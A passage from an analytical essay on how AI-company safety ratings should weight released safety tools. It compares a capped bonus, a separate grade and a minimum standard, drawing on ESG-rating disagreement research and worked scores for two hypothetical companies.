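C still leads overall, by 45.3 to 43.4, but the research scores are now misleading. B's has more than doubled and C's has fallen, so a reader would think that B and C do similar amounts of alignment research. A rater who combines research and tool releases into one score should also publish the separate scores.

This option also puts B ahead of C at a lower weight than a separate indicator does, because all the weight comes out of alignment research, where C has its biggest advantage. B takes the lead when tools make up about 32% of the research score, or 8% of the total. The effect would be much smaller in the Future of Life Institute's index, where research determines only about 1/24 of the overall score.

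Combining the indicators for tools and research can prevent double counting. The OECD handbook notes that if two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the weight of both. But correlated scores don't prove that two indicators overlap. In one set of data, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the handbook leaves open whether they measure different aspects of technology use. Scores for tools and research could be correlated because good researchers also build good tools, so the rater has to look at the work behind each score to check for overlap.

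### A capped bonus

With a bonus, the rater works out the score from the other four areas and then adds up to 5 points for tools:

B = 38.75 + 5 × 0.90 = 43.25

C = 47.5 + 5 × 0.10 = 48

Companies lose no points for not releasing tools, and everyone can see how much a release could change a score at most. A company that trails by more than 5 points can't catch up by releasing tools, however good they are. In this example, the cap would have to exceed about 10.9 points for B to overtake C.

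Any cap is somewhat arbitrary, and even a small bonus can change the order of companies with similar scores. A low cap also gives companies little reason to make expensive tools. If Gemma Scope 2 and a set of safety prompts could both earn most of the 5 points, a company interested only in its score would write the prompts. A company that already has the full bonus would also gain no points from another release.

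I would still be wary of raising the cap to solve this, because a higher cap would also let tools make up for more serious weaknesses. A rater can do more by reserving most of the bonus for tools with good evidence of use and effectiveness.

### A separate grade

The rater could also publish the tool score next to the total without combining them. B would then have 38.75 overall and 90 for tools, while C would have 47.5 and 10. A business looking for a guard model could use the tool score, and someone worried about the companies' most powerful models could ignore it. The rater wouldn't have to decide how many points of tools are worth a point of alignment research.

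But many readers and journalists only look at the overall ranking, so a tool grade in small print would probably have little influence on companies. AI Lab Watch had a similar problem with its scores. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, but a reader replied that the website seemed much more focused on the scores.

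A prominent grade for released tools could also mislead people. Company B could advertise its 90 for tools as a safety score without mentioning its 15 for alignment research. Calling the grade "tools for other developers" instead of "safety contribution" would make this harder.

### A minimum standard

A rating could also give no credit for tools until a company meets a minimum standard on its own models. B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies businesses for their social and environmental performance, recently moved from points to minimum requirements. Its old system required 80 points out of 200, with no minimum in any one area, according to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*. A company could make up for poor performance in one category by doing very well in another, as Beauty Independent's *Facing Criticism, B Lab Unveils Stronger B Corp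 Certification Standards* reported. B Lab now requires companies to meet its standards on all seven topics and no longer scores them.

This stops companies from offsetting a weakness with a strength, but it also discards information. B Lab considered distinguishing companies that exceeded its requirements but decided against it. For now, it has also stopped recognising business models designed to benefit others, such as restoring natural environments. These are probably the closest equivalent to releasing safety tools. B Lab says it still values them and attributes the pause to new European rules and limited resources. Its experience therefore supports having a minimum standard more than it supports ignoring everything above that standard.

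AI raters can base a standard on existing practice. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards that includes only defences AI developers already run. A company would find it hard to call such a standard impossible to meet, but if common practice is poor, the standard will be too.

Whether B gets credit for its tools depends on what the standard covers. If it requires at least 40 on testing and safeguards, B passes and gets full credit for its tools despite its weak alignment research. If it also requires 40 on alignment research, B gets no credit. A standard meant to stop tools from making up for weak alignment research therefore has to include alignment research.

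A strict cut-off also gives small differences a large effect. Suppose tools count as a fifth equal part of the total only if a company scores at least 50 on both testing and safeguards. If B raised its safeguards score from 49 to 50, its total would jump from 39.75 to 50. With a capped bonus, it would rise only to 44.5.

Combining a minimum standard with an average can also penalize a company for meeting the standard. Suppose C meets the standard and B doesn't, so only C's tools count. C's total falls from 47.5 to 40 because its tool score is so low. If C had released no tools, its total would be 38, putting it behind B, which would stay at 38.75 because it failed the standard. A bonus avoids this problem because meeting the standard can then never lower a company's total.

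### Disagreements over scope, measurement and weight

Raters may disagree about tools for reasons other than the weight they assign. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) studied a similar problem in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance, which investors use to choose shares. It compared six agencies' scores for the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

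To find out why the ratings differed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how much weight each agency gave each category, and split the differences into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share of disagreement | Equivalent for released tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters assess the same thing in different ways | 56% | One counts downloads, another tests how much harm a guard catches |
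| Scope | Raters include different things | 38% | One counts tools, another leaves them out |
| Weight | Raters give the same thing different importance | 6% | One gives tools 5%, another 20% |

These are averages, and the shares vary a lot between agencies. For two ratings owned by the same company, scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still contributed little. The paper concludes that agreeing on weights would make the agencies' ratings only slightly more consistent.

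The weight of tools still matters. B and C change places at 9.9%, and changing weights can alter rankings a great deal even when the data stays the same. The OECD ranked 23 countries on technology using the same eight indicators and five ways of setting weights. Finland came first every time, but Norway ranged from fifth to 16th. The 6% figure also doesn't cover the choice between giving tools no credit and giving them some, which Berg and colleagues would class as a difference in scope.

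Two raters who give tools the same weight can still rank B and C differently if they measure tools differently. Suppose both give tools 20% of the total. One rates the tools' quality and openness, gives B 90 and C 10, and puts B first by 49 to 40. The other estimates how much risk the tools remove, gives B 27 and C 3, and puts C first by 38.6 to 36.4. The raters could argue about weights without noticing that they are measuring different things.

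Berg and colleagues also found that when an agency scored a company well in one category, it tended to score it well in others. This tendency accounted for about 15% of the variation in category scores, possibly because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so their general opinion of a company affects every score they give it. An organisation that rates AI companies could reduce this risk by having one person score every company's tools and another score governance.

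Raters don't all need to use the same weight. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising sustainability ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could then manipulate. The same concern applies to tool releases, because nobody yet has a reliable measure of how much risk a release removes.

A rater who needs a numerical weight can ask a panel of experts. In one method the OECD describes, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the rater averages the results. This method works best with no more than 10 to 12 indicators. The experts should know the whole subject rather than specialise in one indicator, so people who build guard models shouldn't decide alone how much guard models count.

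Even then, the rater should look at the individual answers. If five experts gave tools weights of 0, 5, 5, 10 and 30%, the average would be 10%, and B would beat C by about an eighth of a point only because one expert chose 30%. The median weight, 5%, would leave C more than 4 points ahead.

### Publishing the rating

A rater can make the choice of weight much easier to judge by publishing three things.

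1. **What the credit stands for.** The rater should say whether the points reward effort, openness or risk reduced outside the company, and use evidence that fits. Download counts, for example, can't show how much effort a tool took.
2. **Every company's score with and without the credit.** Readers can then see which companies gain and whether anyone's rank depends on tools.
3. **The weight at which ranks change.** For any two companies, the rater can calculate it from the lead without tools and the trailing company's advantage on tools:

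weight at which they tie = lead without tools / (lead without tools + advantage on tools)

For B and C, this gives 8.75 / (8.75 + 80) ≈ 9.9%. If the trailing company has no advantage on tools, no weight below 100% will put it ahead. The formula works only if the other areas keep their relative weights, so a rater who takes all the weight from research needs a separate calculation.

With tools at 5% of the total, the published table might look like this:

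| Company | Score without tools | Score with tools at 5% | Rank without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 47.5 | 45.6 | 1, 1 |
| B | 38.75 | 41.3 | 2, 2 |

The rater would also report that B takes the lead at a weight of 9.9%, or at 26.7% if tools keep only 30% of their value. Readers could then see that the chosen weight would have to roughly double to change the order. If the rater had chosen 9%, the ranking would deserve much less confidence.

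A rater using a capped bonus should instead publish the cap at which ranks change, which is 10.9 points for B and C. If an edition credits tools for the first time, the rater should also recalculate the previous edition's scores on the same basis. Otherwise, readers could mistake a change in the rules for a change in a company's behaviour.

The Future of Life Institute can't currently calculate these weights for its index because its reviewers give only one grade per domain. In any domain where a released tool might count, it could ask each reviewer for two grades, one that takes the tool into account and one that ignores it. It could then publish only the averages, which would show how much tools had changed each company's score while keeping individual grades confidential.
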